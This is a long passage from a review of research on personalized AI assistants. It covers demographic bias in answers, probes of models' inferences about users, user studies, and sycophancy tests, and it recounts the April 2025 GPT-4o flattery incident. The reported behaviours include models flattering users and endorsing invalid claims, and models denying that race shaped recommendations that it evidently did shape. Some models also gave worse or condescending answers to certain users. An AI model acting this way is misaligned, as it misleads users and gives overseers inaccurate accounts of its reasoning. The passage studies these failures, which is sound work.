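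The net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent on random chats. Story writing had the highest rates, above 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but every other model averaged below 1 percent on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped, since net rates for four of the models were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before it.

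For GPT-4o mini, net rates were about twice as high when the name was stored in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the user's custom instructions. This may be because the custom instructions came with a message that the profile was irrelevant to 99 percent of requests.

The results for race are less certain. GPT-4o's judgments correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.67 for comparisons of Black- and White-sounding names and 0.34 for Hispanic- and White-sounding ones. Name swaps are also a narrow test. Eloundou and colleagues point out that groups differ in how they write and what they ask about, and swapping names changes neither. Their prompts were all in English, whereas *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) swaps names in Spanish-language requests for advice.

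### Stated backgrounds and wrong answers

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found much larger effects from short biographies. They put a bio before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. In one experiment, the bios differed in level of education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly.

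| Model | No bio | American, high education | Iranian, high education | American, low education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude lost 26 points with the less educated Iranian's bio but only 4 with the less educated American's. GPT-4 showed no significant change with these bios, although it lost 2 to 3 points with another set of less educated bios. Llama 3 did much worse with every bio, including the highly educated American's. Much of its drop therefore probably came simply from having a bio in the prompt, so comparing bios with each other is a better test of unequal treatment than comparing them with a prompt that has no bio.

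Claude also refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a bio. The researchers describe many of these responses as condescending or mocking, but in some, Claude seems to have played the person in the bio instead of answering them. For example, when a user from a Russian village asked how to invest and beat inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The user gets no useful answer in either case, but a developer would fix role confusion differently from prejudice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated bios are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results.

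### Recommendations that follow race

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 synthetic requests for university or neighborhood recommendations. Some requests used a dialect associated with a racial group, some mentioned a related detail, such as an organization that serves Black communities, and some stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). The researchers used government data to calculate the average share of the user's racial group in the recommended places.

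For users who weren't White, stating their race raised this share the most. Associated mentions raised it less but consistently, and dialect had little or no effect. Users who state their race explicitly also ask the model to consider it, so the effect may be what they wanted. The effect of associated mentions is more worrying, because someone who volunteers with a Black organization may not be Black and hasn't asked for race to affect the advice.

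The researchers also asked each model whether race had influenced its recommendations. The next table shows the average percentage of Black residents in the neighborhoods recommended to Black users, broken down by the model's answer. For comparison, it also shows the average for users who gave no sign of their race.

| Model | Said race mattered | Did not say so | No sign of race |
|---|---|---|---|
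| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8 | 17.8 | 11.3 |

The models were most likely to acknowledge race when the user had stated it. But even when they denied its influence, the neighborhoods they recommended had more Black residents, on average, than those recommended to users whose race was unknown. Any single denial could still be true, but asking the assistant is clearly not a reliable way to detect the effect.

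Removing identity cues doesn't make the recommendations neutral. White users got similar results whether or not they revealed their race, so Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default already suits White users better. This conclusion depends on their measure, since a Black student choosing a university may care more about cost than about how many Black students attend. Adaptation can also be narrow even when the user wants it. The neighborhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8 percent of the Black population of the cities tested.

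### Different cues for the same group

Dialect tests are especially hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay prompts in African American English and in the style of a second-language speaker, then used an automatic scorer to grade seven models' essays. They report a disparity only in Alpaca, an older open model, but by their own significance threshold six of the seven models had one. The direction of the disparity varied between models, so the results don't show a consistent penalty for one dialect. The rewriting also changed the task. In one prompt, the instruction to "use specific reasons" became only "Why you say that?" in the African American English version.

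Studies from 2026 confirm that identity cues change answers, but their results make it harder to generalize from one cue to a whole group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) analyzed 14.8 million requests for advice. Different cues for the same group changed answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and estimates of bias between groups were unstable. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), models often scored lower for White personas and higher for Black ones when past conversations supplied the cue. On two of the datasets, stating the persona's race had the opposite effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests whether the penalty that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found requires a stated identity or also occurs when dialect is the only cue.

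Differences in accuracy haven't disappeared either. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that identity cues still made answers to objective questions worse, although the models had the relevant knowledge in every case. Their method neutralizes identity details that don't matter to a question and keeps those that do. It reduced identity-dependent bias by an average of 77 percent across 18 identities and four benchmarks. The newer studies don't establish whether the strongest assistants of late 2026 have a gap as large as Claude 3 Opus's. Finding out would require testing them with the same bios and questions.

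### Reading and changing the model's guess

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, whereas an identity swap changes the input and measures the output. They trained linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations, on synthetic conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. On new synthetic conversations, the best probes identified these attributes with 94 to 98 percent accuracy.

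A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the user's attributes, because the probe might only be detecting the wording of the messages. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words and letter sequences in the users' messages, and these reached 91 to 98 percent accuracy, so the synthetic users evidently revealed their attributes through their wording. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

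Changing the model's activations provides stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues added a vector that pushed the activations toward one value of an attribute, such as male or female, while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 could match the answers to the settings for 93 to 100 percent of the questions. Some of the changes affected factual claims. For example, when asked about transportation to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it said there were no direct flights.

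This shows that the representation can change answers, but not how much ordinary answers depend on it. The researchers built a dashboard called TalkTuner that shows users the model's estimates about them, and tried it with 19 people. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were correct 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, they were correct 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women. When the dashboard wrongly identified one man as a woman, the model was also suggesting dresses to him. This is some evidence that the probes detect something the model uses in ordinary conversation.

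Later work extends these methods to newer models but also shows their limits. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) probes and steers 13 attributes in three open models. It compares steering with random changes to the activations, which helps separate the effect of an attribute from the effect of any disturbance. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that editing a written profile of a reader's tastes moved the model's internal representation smoothly. But the representation evidently reflected the profile's text and not the reader's actual taste. A probe of it identified the reader's favorite genre only 44.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for always guessing the most common genre.

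*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* adds that models don't appear to connect a name or past conversations with their internal representation of a stated identity. This could help explain why different cues for the same group have different effects.

### When the answer should change

A test that treated every difference as unfair would penalize useful adaptation. In many cases, one part of an answer should change and another should not:

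| Cue and request | Should change | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| British spelling in a question about painkillers | Spelling and drug names | Medical accuracy |
| Stated location in a question about eviction | The law that applies | Completeness and willingness to help |
| A history of eating disorders in a question about dieting | Safety advice | Accuracy and respect |

Tenants in Berlin and Texas need different legal information, so giving both the same answer would fail at least one of them. But an assistant shouldn't infer which law applies from a user's spelling, because someone who writes "colour" could be in London, Toronto or Sydney. It could ask where the user lives, or say which country's law it is describing. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest answering the football question by describing both balls.

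*Safer for Whom?* (2026) examines the third case with real questions from an eating disorder support forum, presented alone or with bios that vary the user's body mass index, gender, race and vulnerability to eating disorders. Giving more cautious advice to a vulnerable user may be good care, but making the same change because of the user's race would be hard to justify.

Jin and colleagues propose three questions for deciding whether implicit personalization is acceptable. Does the adapted answer do more good than the general one, for whom and over what period? Does using the person's background break any law, such as privacy or discrimination law? And do people accept the practice after public discussion, with users informed and asked for consent?

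Whether a model should adapt its answer to a user's inferred background depends on how often the inference is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a cue identifies the background correctly 80 percent of the time. If adapting gains 1 over a general answer when the inference is right and loses 5 when it is wrong, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the general answer is better. If a mistake loses only 0.5, as it might with spelling, the expected value is +0.7.

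Kantharuban and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that a model should use a person's identity only when that person wants it to, and should always disclose when it does. This is sensible for advice about where to live or study, but seems excessive for spelling, where few users would want a disclosure.

As with memory, a test should penalize too little adaptation as well as too much. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) compares how well models that process speech adapt to a speaker's gender or age on request with how much they stereotype when not asked to adapt. For gender, models that stereotyped less also tended to personalize less.

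Even when users ask for personalization, a model may treat them as typical members of a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles raised five of seven models' average accuracy in matching people's values, by up to 0.27, but only by moving the models' answers toward a group prototype. The paper therefore proposes measuring whether personalization preserves the differences between individuals. Under that standard, a model told that two users are both 70 should still give them different advice if their values differ.

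## Experiments with people: what they prefer and how it affects them

In earlier tests, people preferred personalized answers from FSPO and PReF to a generic model's, but neither test included a model trained on everyone's pooled choices. Kirk and colleagues included one in PRISM-X. In September 2025, they invited back the people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset almost two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned. Each talked with four models without knowing which was which.

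The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it. The pooled model was the same model after DPO training on the choices of all PRISM participants. The individual model was trained with P-DPO, which learns soft tokens for each participant from that person's choices. The prompted model received a description of the participant in its prompt. The description contained demographics and, for some participants, a GPT-4o summary of their past preferences.

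Participants did this four times, once each about anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they wrote an opening message and chose the best of the four answers. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The table compares ratings and prices with those of the generic model, and gives the average length of the first answer in characters. It gives one combined length for the two tuned models.

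| Model | Opening choices | Rating | Weekly price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 | 262 |

Training on pooled choices produced three quarters of the individual model's lead over the generic one. The individual model's rating was 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, a statistically significant but small difference. When participants first chose one of the two tuned models, they chose the individual one 53 percent of the time, and the two did not differ significantly in the final rankings. The tuned models' advantage over the generic one held across all four topics, including emotional wellbeing, which the PRISM data had not covered.

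The prices follow the same order, but they were hypothetical, and the tuned models differed by only 10 cents a week. The highest-rated model also had the highest price in 72 percent of cases. But the model favored by a participant's behavior, such as the one they spoke to first, matched the one favored by their explicit judgments in only about 30 to 39 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

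Participants also said which opening answer felt most personalized, and in 79 percent of trials they chose the one they liked best. The prompted model's answers felt the least personalized, even though it was given a description of the participant. People may be inferring personalization from how much they like an answer, so asking them whether an assistant's answers seem personalized is a poor test of whether they are.

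### How far the comparison reaches

The individual model had little data to learn from, since most participants had held only six conversations for PRISM. The age of the data was probably a smaller problem. When participants reread the instructions for AI models they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

The pooled model may also have had an advantage it would lack with new users, because its training data included these same participants' choices. If they returned to the same topics, it could have matched their preferences based on their prompts alone. Conversations lasted only about five turns with each model, so any benefit that builds up over months would not appear. All the tuned models had only 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading assistants have.

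The prompted model's poor result needs the most careful interpretation. Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between their prompts as minimal, but the mean rating was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the added summary. The generic model's mean works out at about 59. Compared with the generic model, demographics alone therefore seem to have made the answers worse, while demographics plus the summary made little difference. The researchers didn't optimize these prompts and used only Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and they expect prompting to work better with stronger models.

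### Length, flattery and friendliness

Some of the tuned models' appeal came from longer answers, despite the 50-word limit on answers in their PRISM training data. An opening answer 100 characters longer had 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length itself caused this, the prompted model's shorter answers would have multiplied its odds by about 0.82 relative to the generic model, close to the measured 0.80. The tuned models' longer answers would have multiplied their odds by 1.25, but the measured figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the individual one.

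So length could explain nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage, most of the pooled model's gain and a little over half of the individual model's. This rough calculation agrees with Kirk and colleagues' adjustment for length. The individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one on every measure they adjusted, while the pooled model's lead shrank more than the individual model's.

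The tuned models also behaved differently. GPT-5.4 scored every model's side of the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the researchers estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding length and the other traits constant. Multiplying the change in a trait's score by its estimated relationship to ratings gives a rough idea of how much that change contributed.

| Trait | Increase in tuned models | Rating points per unit | Product |
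|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

Sycophancy here includes flattery, and relationship-seeking means acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Together they account for almost as many points as the more specific content. These are correlations, so people may not have liked the flattery itself. The increases also combine the pooled and individual models, so they don't show that individual training makes a model more sycophantic than pooled training does. Still, they suggest that people making quick judgments reward some traits that may not be good for them.

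### What people think of profiling

Kirk and colleagues asked the same participants to rate six ways of personalizing an assistant on usefulness, comfort and how much control they would have. Participants rated methods that use what people deliberately provide, such as stated preferences and ratings of answers, higher (74.2 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physiological responses (52.5).

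Participants rated these passive methods higher for usefulness than for comfort or control. Chat history fell in the middle. The individual model learned from ratings, one of the more acceptable sources. But the question covered only the source of the data, not what a provider could infer from them.

### Simulated copies of the participants

Because many methods in this field have only been tested on simulated users, Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, values and instructions for AI models. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the real participant's four conversations. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

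| | Correlation with people's overall preferences | Correct favorite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 32.3% |
| The participants' own consistency | – | 68.8% |

The high correlations are weak evidence because they compare only four numbers. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalization. When it held its own conversations, it got the order right but guessed the favorite no more often than a rule that always named the individual model. Judging by the opening choices, that rule would be right about 32 percent of the time.

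As with survey answers, the averages can match even when individual guesses are poor. A simulator that picked models at random in the proportions of people's opening choices would name the right favorite in only 26 percent of trials. GPT-4o's errors also partly canceled out. After its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45 percent of the time and the model in the last position best 7 percent of the time. Positions were randomized, so this bias made individual guesses less accurate without favoring any model overall.

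The 68.8 percent figure measures how often a participant's highest-rated model was also the one they ranked first in the same trial, so it isn't a strict ceiling. People asked again a week later would probably agree with themselves less often, which would narrow the gap.

The simulated participants also chose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people raised abortion, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and recent news. On the scale from 1 to 10, simulated users averaged 3.4 for sycophancy toward the assistant, compared with 1.2 for real people. In real conversations, a more sycophantic message from either side tended to precede a more sycophantic reply from the other. In simulated ones, the model became less sycophantic after a sycophantic message from the user. Tests with simulated users could therefore miss the mutual flattery that develops with real ones.

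Simulated users can still help find large average differences between models, but small gains for simulated individuals are weak evidence that real individuals would benefit. GPT-4o with a persona in its prompt is a simple simulator by 2026 standards. Newer simulators may do better, but their developers would need to show this by comparing the simulators' choices with real people's.

### What agreement does to people's judgment

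If people reward sycophancy, its effects on them matter. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that took one side or the other for eight turns.

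The table shows how the approving version changed answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving one. Repair means willingness to apologize, improve the situation or change one's own behavior.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
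| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read an approving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) changed these effects, although people trusted the supposed AI less. In the live chat, people trusted the approving model 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again.

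These differences are between an approving model and a disapproving one, with no neutral assistant for comparison. The approving model may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval. It is also unclear whether the approving model misled people in the live chat. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgment because outside readers had judged them, but they didn't involve participants' real relationships.

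*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and found a weaker result. In the study, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one of the two. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from belief in being right and willingness to apologize, so the results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. But much of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found could have come from the disapproving model.

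### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. At the end, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 percent of the time.

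People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic AI narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them, and scored no lower on intellectual humility. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so its drop needs replication more than the main results do.

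In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor sycophancy but would not capture that many users had chosen it for something other than its advice.

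A longer trial tested both friendliness and memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and chose at random whether it could use a participant's earlier conversations.

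In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, so ratings from a single session would have greatly overestimated their lasting appeal. But averaged over the month, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this gap grew over time. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

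Memory had no effect on how engaging, likable or helpful people found the model. This is the most direct evidence here on whether remembering a user improves an assistant, but participants only had short conversations on assigned subjects, either personal matters or British politics. Memory might help more with long projects or practical tasks, where users would otherwise have to repeat details.

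### Filter bubbles

Since the early 2010s, critics have warned that personalized search engines and news feeds create "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with. This worry combines three possible effects that need not occur together: people may get narrower information, form stronger opinions, or become more similar to one another. For example, an assistant that agrees with everyone could strengthen opinions on both sides of an issue, driving people apart. A pooled assistant that gives everyone the same answer could make people more alike without strengthening their opinions.

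*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) tested the first two effects by asking 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as forgiving student loans, and write a short essay. Participants used either a web search engine or a neutral GPT-4 assistant, both drawing on the same balanced set of documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the share of queries opposing that person's view from the share supporting it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for web search and 15 to 16 for the assistant. People made about 3.5 queries each with the assistant, so 15 points is about half a query.

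More one-sided questions didn't clearly lead to narrower reading. Counting only material that took a side, 58 percent of the articles web users opened supported their view, and assistant users spent 60 percent of their reading time on answers that supported theirs. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that web users were selective too, but at a later stage.

Opinions didn't shift in either group, and the essays were equally one-sided. The only sign of polarization came when participants read two new articles, one supporting their side and one opposing it. The gap in their agreement with the two articles was about 1 point larger on a five-point scale after participants used the assistant.

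A second experiment is closer to personalization, because the assistant's slant depended on what the participant had said beforehand. The researchers recruited 148 more people and gave each an assistant that either supported or opposed their view. They compared this group with the 75 people who had used the neutral assistant in the first experiment.

| Assistant | Excess of supporting queries | Change toward own view | Excess of supporting sentences in essay |
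|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 42.9 points | +0.27 | 51.7 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 0.00 | 34.8 points |
| Opposing | 12.3 points | +0.08 | 15.6 points |

The agreeing assistant strongly affected what people asked. It changed their opinions much less, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, and the difference from the neutral assistant narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants rated the agreeing assistant as hardly more biased than the neutral one, so they might not notice such a slant in daily use. The opposing assistant made essays more balanced, but people's questions and opinions weren't significantly less one-sided than with the neutral assistant.

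The neutral group took part earlier, so chance differences between the two rounds of recruitment could have affected the comparison. One session of about 20 minutes is also too short to reveal a gradual change. Ibrahim and colleagues cite later research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people with more extreme political views, which suggests that opinions can change more than they did here.

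The experiments by Sharma and colleagues compared people's views with their own earlier ones, so they can't show whether users become more alike. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a pooled or a personalized assistant for several weeks and measure how the spread of opinions changes in each group. They would need to measure the spread within political camps as well as across the whole population, because an agreeable assistant might make each camp's members more alike while moving the camps further apart.

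## Tests and incidents: sycophancy and weakened safety

An assistant is often right to agree with its user. It has nothing to correct if a user writes that smoking causes cancer or that finishing a marathon felt wonderful, but it should object if the user writes that a new investment can't lose money. A test that counted all agreement as sycophancy would penalize good answers, and it would penalize personalized assistants most because they are meant to suit the user.

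*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The researchers, who work at Meta, built SycoDrift, a test set of 3,298 user messages, or probes. Each probe is designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 synthetic personas through tactics such as flattery, emotional pressure or persistence. Labels record whether the user's claim is invalid, contested or unverifiable, how much is at stake, and how open the user seems to disagreement.

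A language model grades each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Validation counts as inappropriate agreement only when the claim is labeled invalid. The grader matched the majority judgment of three of the authors on 275 of 299 responses (92.0 percent) and expert judgments on 92.9 percent of 99 others. The three authors discussed disputed cases before settling their labels, so the grader would probably agree less often with people who judge alone. The main measure also ignores needless objections, so an assistant that challenged every claim would get a perfect score.

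### Where the pressure to agree comes from

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first used the grader on three datasets of human choices. Two of them, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, appeared in earlier sections. The third, Chatbot Arena, contains votes from members of the public who compared two models' answers on a website. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

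| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that people's preference for agreement is modest and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The HH-RLHF figures fit this conclusion, but Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement more on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Their votes are also the closest of the three to the feedback a deployed assistant collects.

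Training can magnify even a modest majority preference if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

The researchers ran a training experiment with automatic judges. Developers often have a language model score answers during training according to a written rubric. The researchers selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make such a judge reward sycophancy, and had Claude Opus write the rubrics. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

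For each value, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B once with a rubric that stressed it and once with a rubric that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88 percent with the first type of rubric and 36.93 percent with the second, a gap of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric produced 37.89 percent, so stressing these values added only about 2 points. But the gap had been 1.07 points at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, so longer training might have widened it further. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The danger therefore seems to come from rubrics that define a good value as agreement, which developers can check for before training.

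Personalization had the largest effect. Fourteen models received the same probes preceded by different text, including a one-paragraph profile of the user and conversations of about 32,000 tokens.

| Text before the probe | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then science, math and coding questions | +2.42 |
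| A conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another persona's profile | Little change |
| Science, math and coding questions, no profile | −1.45 |

Without added text, the average rate was 34.2 percent when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6 percent at the middle level and 14.0 percent when the user seemed open. These average about 22 percent, so a profile directly before the probe raised the rate by roughly a third. It raised the rate in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Because the personas are synthetic and the probes are meant to provoke sycophancy, the test measures how sensitive models are to a profile, not how often assistants give in to real users.

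### Profiles from real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real people's conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions each. The researchers then had five models give advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's chat history. The conflicts, like the imagined disputes in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, came from Reddit posts whose readers had sided against the writer. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

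The history was either the conversations themselves or a memory profile that a language model had distilled from them. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
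| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The large effects of memory profiles may not come from the profiles alone, because the prompt that supplied them also told the model to personalize its answer. The figures for Llama 4 Scout are weaker evidence than the others because the researchers excluded 38 percent of the students' conversations, in which the model had responded with gibberish. ChatGPT also rewrote the Reddit posts as more general scenarios, which may have removed some of the details that readers had based their verdicts on.

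In both studies, a short profile usually raised agreement more than a long conversation did, and models differed greatly. Each study also included a fairly recent model that hardly changed, Claude 4.6 Opus in one and GPT 5.1 in the other, so giving a model information about its user doesn't inevitably cause the effect. In OP-Bench, memory also made models more likely to accept users' false claims.

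The studies found different effects from context unrelated to the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that science questions in the context slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. For the first two models, this is close to the effect of the students' own conversations, so most of that effect may not have come from personalization.

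Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely two models' explanations of political issues reflected their views. Giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer the student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. Evidently a model must know something about a person to slant an explanation toward their politics, although it can flatter their conduct without that knowledge.

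### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The company finished the release the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered people and also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

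The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

As an invented example, suppose a correction scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction wins 0.80 to 0.66. Changing only the weights, to 0.5 each, makes the flattering answer win 0.75 to 0.65.

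OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show whether they like it for the wrong reasons. In PRISM-X, too, the models people preferred were more sycophantic.

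OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad increase. The later experiments don't contradict this, since they found large effects in some models and almost none in others.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavior problems block a release even when user data looked good, and to try some models with volunteers first. Its shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It also promised more personalization, including a choice of default personalities, saying that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this statement to April 29.

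That remedy would help people who dislike flattery, but those who enjoy it could choose more of it. The incident is evidence about training on user ratings, not about models fitted to individual users, because everyone received the same update. OpenAI also published no test that isolated the effect of each change.

### Feedback from susceptible users

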